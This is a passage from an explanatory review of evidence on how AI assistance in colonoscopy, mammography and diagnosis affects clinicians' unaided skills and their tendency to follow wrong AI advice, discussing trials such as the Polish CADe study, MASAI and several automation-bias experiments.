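The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. Their odds ratio of 1.03 indicates practically no change between the first phase and the last, after the software was removed. Their rate looks higher in the last phase, but those patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors find fewer polyps in patients with that disease. The experienced doctors did about equally well in all three phases.

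The study was too small to rule out a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that each group needed 688 colonoscopies per phase for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The inexperienced doctors did only 476 in the last phase, and three of them did 25 or fewer. The lower end of the interval for the experienced doctors, 0.76, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Results for individual doctors varied widely. Three of the experienced doctors did worse after the software was removed and three did better, as would be expected by chance if the software had no effect.

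Ordinary learning also complicates the results for the inexperienced group. Their last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first, and inexperienced doctors would normally improve in that time. If CADe had held some of them back, this improvement could have cancelled out the effect. This is less of a concern for the experienced doctors, who completed the phases faster and had less left to learn.

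### Why the three studies may disagree

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing matters. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If doctors get used to waiting for the software to mark polyps, this habit might affect their work on AI-free days but fade within weeks or months after they stop using the software. In that case, the Polish result would better indicate what happens when the system breaks down for a day, and the Norwegian result what happens when a clinic cancels its subscription.

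This explanation does not account for the Japanese result. The doctors there also used CADe for only some patients throughout the study, yet their unaided ADR held up. Perhaps it dipped at first and recovered as they got used to switching. Okumura and colleagues could easily have missed an early dip, because their curves show change over the three years after installation, whereas Budzyń and colleagues looked only at the first three months.

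The different measures could also explain part of the disagreement. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small adenomas, as the steady rate of advanced adenomas suggests, the Norwegian study would not have detected a similar loss because it ignored polyps under 5 mm. Norway's experienced doctors also gained nothing from CADe while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been unenthusiastic about the software, and some endoscopists find its alert sound disturbing. If the Norwegian doctors paid little attention to CADe, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

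The studies may also disagree less than they seem to. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 has a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89, which overlaps with the interval for Norway's experienced doctors. An odds ratio of 0.8 would be compatible with both, and would mean a fall of about four percentage points in the Polish centres instead of six. A temporary effect on attention, exaggerated in Poland by a heavier workload, would fit most of the evidence, but a large and permanent loss of skill would not, at least for doctors who were already experienced when the software was introduced.

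### Effects on the control groups of trials

The Polish study suggests that the trials supporting CADe may overstate its benefit. In most of them, the same doctors examine some patients with the software and others without it. If using AI lowers doctors' unaided ADR, patients in the control group get a worse examination than they would have had before the trial. Suppose a doctor's ADR was 28% before the clinic bought the software, remains 28% with it, and drops to 22% without it. A trial at that clinic would report a gain of six percentage points, although patients examined with the software would be no better off than before the purchase. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility in their paper, and added in their reply to the letters that many observational studies have found no benefit from CADe.

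Hsu and colleagues looked for this problem in their Taiwanese trial. ADR in the control group was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second, so the doctors' unaided performance did not deteriorate as they used the software more. This comparison cannot rule out a drop in the first few weeks, or a drop before the trial if some of the doctors had already used CADe elsewhere.

Dominitz and colleagues avoided the problem by randomising hospitals instead of patients. ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 veterans' hospitals that received CADe devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 control hospitals. Doctors at the control hospitals had no CADe devices at work to become dependent on, yet the hospitals with CADe still gained nearly five percentage points relative to them. Weakened control groups therefore cannot fully explain the benefit in other trials.

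Five points is at the lower end of the range Shinozaki and colleagues found, so weakened control groups may still have inflated some of the trial results. But doctors in the veterans' hospitals could leave the devices off, which would also shrink the measured benefit. The study did not test how doctors who had CADe performed without it, and Dominitz and colleagues say the risk of deskilling remains undetermined.

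### Trainees who learned with the software

All the Polish doctors had learned colonoscopy long before CADe existed. For trainees, the concern is never-skilling, but a study from Kraków offers evidence against it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study covered the first 1,000 examinations each doctor did independently and without AI.

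The doctors who had trained with CADe had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found serrated lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%, and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although the time was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned to look in more detail because of frequent alerts during training. This result is roughly the opposite of what Levartovsky and Kopylov feared, and the software was the same as in the Polish decline.

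The study included 6,000 patients, but it is less conclusive than that number makes it look because it compared only two groups of three doctors. Endoscopists differ a great deal in ability and diligence. If the software had made no difference and the six doctors had been divided at random, the three best would all have been in the CADe group one time in 20. The study is therefore weak evidence that CADe improves training, though it does count against the idea that trainees who use it can't learn to find polyps themselves.

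Trainees may depend on the software even if it does not harm their skills. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies had an ADR of 58.0% with CADe and 47.9% without it. The difference was smaller and not significant among more experienced doctors. A clinic that relies on junior endoscopists would therefore find fewer adenomas when the system failed.

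## Studies of radiologists' skills after computer assistance

Radiologists have used computer assistance for much longer than endoscopists have, but nobody seems to have compared radiologists' unaided reading before and after AI became routine, as the Polish study did for colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, based on a search of four databases in July and August 2026, reports direct evidence of lost unaided skill only in colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, the Polish one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for staff who perform ultrasound scans, reports no direct evidence of deskilling among them.

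*Augmentation or erosion?* may have missed a relevant radiology study, because a single author chose its sources and did not count the Japanese and Norwegian colonoscopy studies.

The gap may exist because a radiology department that runs AI on every image of the relevant kind has no unaided readings left to study, whereas the Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI. The closest evidence comes from older mammography software, experiments with trainees and a large Swedish screening trial.

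### Older software for mammograms

American regulators approved the first CADe software for mammograms in 1998. It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again, and most of them were harmless.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software during that time. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about 30 more of every 1,000 women without cancer got a false alarm. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed.

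Unlike the Polish study, this one had a comparison group, but the radiologists were using the software throughout the second period. The extra false alarms could therefore have come from the marks on the screen without any change in the radiologists' own ability.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared more than 600,000 mammograms that 271 radiologists read with or without the software. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical.

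Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with and without the software. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who catches 90% of cancers unaided would catch about 83% with the software.

Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in talent and training, though the clinics and patients may still have differed. The confidence interval also comes close to 1, so the true effect may be small. If the effect is real, automation bias is a likely explanation. The effect is not a sign of deskilling, since these radiologists did better without the software. But Lehman and colleagues had no record of how well the radiologists read before they first used the software, so a modest loss of unaided skill could have gone unnoticed.

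Current software is much more accurate than the older kind, so the earlier poor results are a weak guide to what it can do. But AuntMinnie reports that an American study by Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI where a single radiologist reads each mammogram.

### Residents who scored X-rays with AI

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, set out to measure whether AI support improves or weakens radiology residents' skills. Eight residents in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third, scored the lung damage on chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19. They gave each of six lung regions 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button and 50 with the AI's scores always showing. Five experienced radiologists had agreed on the correct scores.

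The residents made smaller errors in both AI conditions. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always showing. The three sets contained different X-rays, but the AI sets were not easier, since the experts' average error was slightly larger on those sets than on the unaided one.

The pilot study by Savardi and colleagues did not test the residents without AI afterwards, so it cannot show whether their unaided skills improved or declined. Agreement among the eight residents does not measure learning, because they would agree perfectly if they all copied the software, and might learn nothing from doing so.

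Savardi and colleagues examined what happened when the software was wrong. The experts considered an error of up to two points in the total score acceptable. When the AI's error was between two and three points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When the AI's error was larger, the residents' errors levelled off at an average of just under three points. The researchers call this resilience, and the residents clearly did not follow the software without limit. But their average error on those X-rays was still larger than the experts would accept, and nobody knows how they would have scored the same X-rays without the software.

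The residents asked for AI help in 70% of the cases where they had the choice. According to the results section, they did so more often for mild and moderate disease, but according to the discussion section, they did so more often for severe disease, so it is unclear whether they sought help where they most needed it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they generally preferred to see the AI's answer after forming their own.

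### Trainees tested with the AI switched off

In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on learning. They ran two randomised experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China who had little experience of radiology, and tested them without AI after some had learned with it.

In the first, 336 trainees heard a one-hour lecture and then watched a 25-minute video lesson on ten lung CT scans. For half, the video included AI output, which outlined the suspicious nodule, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. Everyone then classified 30 new scans as cancer or benign, again with or without AI. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the correct diagnoses.

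| AI in the lesson | Correct with AI off | Correct with AI on |
|---|---|---|
| No | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Yes | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Only the AI-off column measures learning. Trainees who had seen AI output in the lesson did 3.2 percentage points better with the AI off (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), which is about one more correct scan out of 30. They improved by raising fewer false alarms. They caught slightly fewer cancers, 75% compared with 79%, although that difference could be chance. In a screening programme, where a missed cancer usually matters more than a false alarm, this might not be an improvement.

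The second experiment tested whether people can learn from AI while using it for the task itself. One group had AI for the first 15 scans only. On the remaining 15, they did better than trainees who had never had AI. This suggests that help with a task doesn't necessarily prevent learning, at least over a single exercise. Neither experiment tested whether the advantage lasted for weeks or would last through years of training in which the AI is always on.

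Learning with AI did not clearly make the trainees better at catching its mistakes. The software misclassified five of the 30 scans. Trainees who had AI during the test rejected those five answers about two-thirds of the time, whether or not they had also had AI in the lesson. He and colleagues report a more favourable result when they count the software as diagnosing cancer only if it gives a probability of at least 95%. But their statistics imply that the software is then wrong on 13 of the 30 scans. A trainee who saw a probability of 80% and correctly diagnosed cancer would count as having overruled the software, so this result is poor evidence that trainees supervised it well.

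The benefit may also have little to do with AI itself. The software showed novices where to look and what mattered, which a good teacher does too. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with software scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert 54, and those who studied alone 38. Twelve residents are too few to show that the software teaches as well as the expert, but both seem to have been better than studying alone.

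The amount of practice probably also matters. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, compares two studies of medical students who trained with AI. Those who trained on 100 cases became better at finding hip fractures, while those who trained on 15 chest X-rays did not do significantly better than a control group. The chest software was also less accurate, since it had to look for many abnormalities instead of one.

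The same review cites a study in which trainees correctly diagnosed 55% of brain MRI scans with AI and 30% without it, and presents this as a sign of educational potential. The result is better evidence that trainees depended on the tool, or at least of how much they would lose if it failed. The trials and the Kraków study of endoscopists together suggest that trainees can learn from AI, but no trial has followed radiology residents who trained with it from the start and then tested them without it as specialists.

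### What the Swedish screening trial measured

The best evidence on how AI affects radiologists' work comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI compared this with using software to set how many radiologists read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of the two approaches.

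The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were supposed to look at these marks only at the end of their reading, but they could see the score from the start.

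Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248, compared with 109,692). The false-positive rate was practically the same in both groups.

A programme can find more cancers by detecting harmless ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was an 18% increase, within the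 20% the trial allowed, so screening with AI met the standard for being no worse. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

These are good results for the assisted programme, but nobody measured how well each radiologist read without AI before and after the trial. A radiologist could have become worse at unaided reading while the programme found more cancers.

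The control group's results do not settle whether working with AI damaged the radiologists' unaided reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. If their unaided reading had declined, the control group should have done worse as the trial went on. Cancer detection in the control group was 5.1 per 1,000 in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial and 5.0 in the full trial. That implies about 4.5 per 1,000 among the later women, but this figure is based on fewer than 60 cancers, and the drop could easily be chance. The figure is also for pairs of radiologists, and one member of a pair can make up for the other's decline. Researchers could use the trial's records for a better analysis by following each radiologist's control readings over time.

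### How a changed workload could affect skill

Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that CT and MRI gave radiologists new images to interpret, while AI can do some of the interpreting. This can quickly reduce how much they practise. Based on MASAI, a radiologist who used to read 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800 if their programme adopted the Swedish system without cutting staff or screening more women. *AI in medicine* (2026), a scoping review of deskilling among physicians, lists seeing fewer cases among the changes that could reduce hands-on learning. No study has shown that fewer cases have this effect in breast screening, so what follows is a hypothesis.

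Radiologists in such a programme would mostly lose practice on normal mammograms. In MASAI's control group, where two radiologists read each mammogram, about 4.8 of every 1,000 readings involved a cancer that the programme found. In the AI group, the figure was between 5.5 and 11, depending on how many of the cancers scored 10 and so had two readers. A radiologist might therefore see about as many cancers in a year as before, but far fewer normal mammograms.

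Reading fewer normal mammograms could either weaken or improve radiologists' skills. Radiologists may need to see thousands of normal mammograms to learn how much healthy breasts vary, and with less of that experience they might raise more false alarms. However, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the existing work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and few signs of cancer. Radiologists who see cancer more often may stay more alert. But when most cancers arrive with a high risk score, radiologists get little practice at suspecting cancers that the software has scored as low risk, which they would need to do to catch its misses.

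Radiologists could also get less feedback. When two radiologists read the same mammogram and disagree, each can learn what the other saw. Under the Swedish system, about nine in ten mammograms have only one reader, who may learn of a missed cancer only when it appears as an interval cancer, perhaps two years later. A screening programme could make up for some of this loss by showing radiologists the cancers they missed.

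AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms and the software cleared the rest. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and the share of women called back for more tests rose by nearly as much. Radiologists in such a programme would never see the cleared mammograms, so even a highly skilled radiologist could not catch a cancer the software had missed.

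Britain may be a good place to test these ideas, because many of its mammogram readers have hardly worked with AI yet. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* studied 22 readers from two British screening centres, who read an average of 6,000 mammograms a year. Only one of them had used AI before. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* reports that EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, is about to start recruiting patients. Researchers could measure the change in unaided skill directly by having the radiologists in such a trial read a set of mammograms before they started using the software, and a comparable set a few years later, again without AI.

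## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

To measure how often doctors accept wrong answers from software, researchers show them AI output for cases with established diagnoses and make sure some of the output is wrong. Some researchers invent the errors, while others include cases that real software got wrong.

When researchers invent an AI's errors, they may put them in easy cases that most doctors would get right alone. Real software tends to fail on cases that are also hard for people, so doctors would get some of those wrong even without its advice. The best experiments therefore also have doctors judge cases unaided. Several well-known experiments only compared doctors' results when the AI was right with their results when it was wrong. That comparison exaggerates the harm of wrong advice, because part of the gap comes from correct advice improving doctors' results.

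These experiments measure how much doctors rely on AI advice while they are using it, not whether they lose skill lastingly. Most of the doctors took part in only one or two sessions.

### Wrong categories for mammograms

Radiologists sum up a mammogram with a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggested categories. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

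| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist thus rated only two or three of the 12 misleading mammograms correctly, while a very experienced one rated five or six correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was.

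Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged a serious gap in the study because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% therefore can't all be attributed to wrong advice, since right advice may have raised the first figure. For example, if very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of such mammograms correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points and the right ones raised it by about 12.

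Some of the lost marks may also have mattered little to patients, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, allowed for this by grouping the categories into benign, intermediate and malignant. But it counted residents as biased whenever their answer matched the AI's wrong one, even if they would have made the same mistake alone.

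### Cancers the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real software. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice while a camera tracked their eyes, first unaided and six weeks later with the software's prompts. The software marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 mammograms from healthy women that it had wrongly marked.

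The software failed to mark 14 cancers. The readers' median sensitivity for these fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it.

The false prompts did no such damage. On the 14 healthy mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% without the prompts to 39% with them, so readers raised fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers would have called back for more tests when they read without the software. When the software showed them three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two would have done so. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the prompts were useful advice, even though they count as errors in the study.

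The order of the readings could also explain the results. Everyone read alone first, and readers who had simply become more reluctant to call women back by the second round would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that the readers' gaze changed only when the software was wrong. A general shift in attitude should have changed it throughout. On the cancers the software missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they read alone.

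That change is small for such a large drop in detection. The evidence that gaze changed only when the software was wrong is also limited. Readers who relied on the software's marks would have searched all unmarked mammograms less carefully, whether or not they showed cancer. But the set contained only six healthy mammograms without marks, too few to detect a small change.

Even so, the main result is plausible, and it agrees with the American study in which radiologists caught fewer cancers with older software than without it. A reader can inspect and reject a false mark, but can find an unmarked cancer only by searching the whole image as carefully as if the software were off. Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but without increasing the number of marks, which lengthen reading times. Lowering the score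 at which a mark appears would reduce missed cancers but add marks, so manufacturers would have to make the software more accurate to achieve both aims.

Prompts can also direct attention usefully. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast radiologists read mammograms with and without AI while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Hall (2025) reports that they looked at the lesions for longer when they had AI. An overall measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy breasts rose by 4%, though sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. Looking where the software points helps radiologists when it marks the right place, but the British readers' results show the harm this habit does when the software marks nothing.

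### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

Doctors also take bad advice from each other. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors are more willing to take it from AI. They had 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

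Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy. Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at resisting it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that doctors who express scepticism about AI will catch its errors.

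Individual doctors differed widely. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both cases right. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both wrong susceptible. But every participant received advice on every case, so nobody knows how many of those X-rays these doctors would have misread without it. A doctor with a 50% chance of misreading each X-ray would get both wrong a quarter of the time even if the advice had no influence.

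Wrong advice was especially damaging for two X-rays with abnormalities in places doctors often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Doctors who made mistakes may have needed to search the image again, not just consider whether the advice sounded reasonable.

The result suggests that automation bias is partly an ordinary tendency to follow advice. AI may still expose doctors to more bad advice than colleagues do. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, whereas software can present its answer first and on every case. Doctors may then look for evidence that fits the answer instead of forming their own view.

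### Biased models and highlighted images

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how much wrong AI advice harms clinicians' performance compared with working unaided. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants working in American hospitals. They read descriptions of patients with sudden respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also received explanations that used the chest X-ray to show what had influenced the model.

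| AI support | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have recovered more than half of it or made it slightly worse. Regulators had recommended explanations to help clinicians notice errors, but this experiment offers little support for that advice.

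One reason may be that the explanations did not address the judgement the clinician had to make. Software can show that it responded to a shadow at the base of the lung, but the clinician already sees the shadow and needs to know whether it is infection or fluid. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that these explanations only approximate how the model reached its output, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, concludes that explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI but can also increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

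The participants also had good evidence for rejecting the biased predictions. Each case included the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and physical examination findings, so they didn't have to examine anyone themselves. A doctor on a ward who had skipped the examination would have had less evidence for rejecting a wrong prediction. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* cites an editorial warning that time pressure in real hospitals would probably make these errors worse.

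### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Language models produce fluent arguments for a diagnosis, whether or not it is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of how physicians respond when a model's diagnosis is wrong. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other 22 received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

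Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups marked the answers for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the correct-advice group and 76.1% in the planted-error group.

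These averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice, since the second group received correct advice on half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the three cases with wrong advice was about twice the average loss. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can show that the training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but not whether it protected them at all. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the benefit of ChatGPT's correct answers.

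### Newer trials in which the models made their own mistakes

In other recent trials, researchers left the model's own errors in place. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries use a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, one at a time. After each answer, they saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

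Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system's help, and only one of the 46 did worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. This is a good result, at least on questions of this type.

But the physicians did not reliably keep a right answer when the system disagreed. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Physicians did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a source supported the system's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where no source seemed to support it.

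Physicians had good reason to consider whether a source seemed to support the system's answer, since the system was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw such support and on 65.8% of the others. When physicians had been wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time otherwise. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive sources, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source.

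In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 short cases with CT or MRI images. They randomly assigned the radiologists to a control group that worked alone or to one of three forms of GPT-4 advice: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

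| Form of advice | GPT-4 correct on its own | Radiologists compared with control group | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25 to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

In this trial, seeing a list of possible diagnoses seems to have made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong first answer, though it could have helped them remember that the first answer may be wrong. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those, the right diagnosis was further down the list, yet radiologists mostly gave the first one.

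The comparison is less clear than the table suggests, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, and the three extra cases it got wrong with the list may have been ones that radiologists also find difficult. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 94.0%, and those who saw the list scored 95.8%. This analysis leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, but some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from more accurate advice rather than better checking.

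Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a language model's written explanation. Physicians were much harder to mislead. AI made them more accurate overall, by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% without. The difference between those two gains could be due to chance. The explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which might help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

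Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones tested in these experiments, so doctors who use them should encounter wrong advice less often. Those doctors won't necessarily be better at recognising it, and may be worse if the remaining mistakes are subtler or if months of good advice have made them less suspicious.

### Whether experience protects

Experience protected doctors from wrong AI advice in one study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they read them with it. With AI, the share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among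 very experienced readers.

Some of the false marks were on harmless variations in the arteries, such as a vessel that splits in two and joins up again. An experienced reader can recognize such a variation and dismiss the mark, but a novice may not know what it is even when looking directly at it. But each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, apparently by three readers, so the groups may have differed in more than experience.

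In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave wrong ratings to more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong AI advice. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists resisted wrong advice more often than doctors from other specialties, but within each group, none of the personal characteristics they measured predicted which doctors would be susceptible to it.

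Experience seems to help less when a prompt is missing. The British readers had a median of 14 years in the job and still overlooked many cancers that they had found alone. Hall notes that they had little experience of working with AI, and more might have taught them where the software tends to fail, but also to trust it. The editorial he quotes warns that experienced radiologists who are used to good software may not notice when an update to it or to the mammography machine makes it less accurate.

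Years in a job are also a poor measure of unaided accuracy. The British study measured unaided accuracy for every reader, but ten readers are too few to show whether the more accurate ones caught more of the software's errors. Chanda and colleagues do show that doctors can know the right answer and still follow wrong advice. The physicians in their study gave up about a third of the correct answers that the system contradicted.

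### The cost of checking

A doctor can check a marked spot quickly because the evidence is in the same image. In the British study, readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more prompts, compared with 25 seconds on those with none. The difference is little more than two seconds per prompt, and some of it probably arose because the images with more prompts were more complicated.

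A written diagnosis takes longer to check. If a chatbot suggests pneumonia in a breathless patient, the doctor has to consider whether heart failure or a blood clot would explain the same symptoms, whether the chatbot failed to account for a finding that does not fit, and whether the findings it received were accurate. This may mean going back to the patient to look at the neck veins and listen to the chest. By then the doctor has done most of the work of diagnosis, so the chatbot saves time mainly for doctors who check less thoroughly.

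*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors find polyps and breast cancers but did not significantly help them with open-ended diagnosis in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Doctors in that trial scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors may have been unable to tell which of its answers to trust. The trial did not measure how they checked the model's answers, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

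The time needed to check the software's output also depends on what the software leaves out. Relative to the time the software is supposed to save, an unmarked mammogram takes as long to check as a written diagnosis, because the reader has to search the whole image. This fits the results of the British readers, who coped with false marks but not with missing ones.

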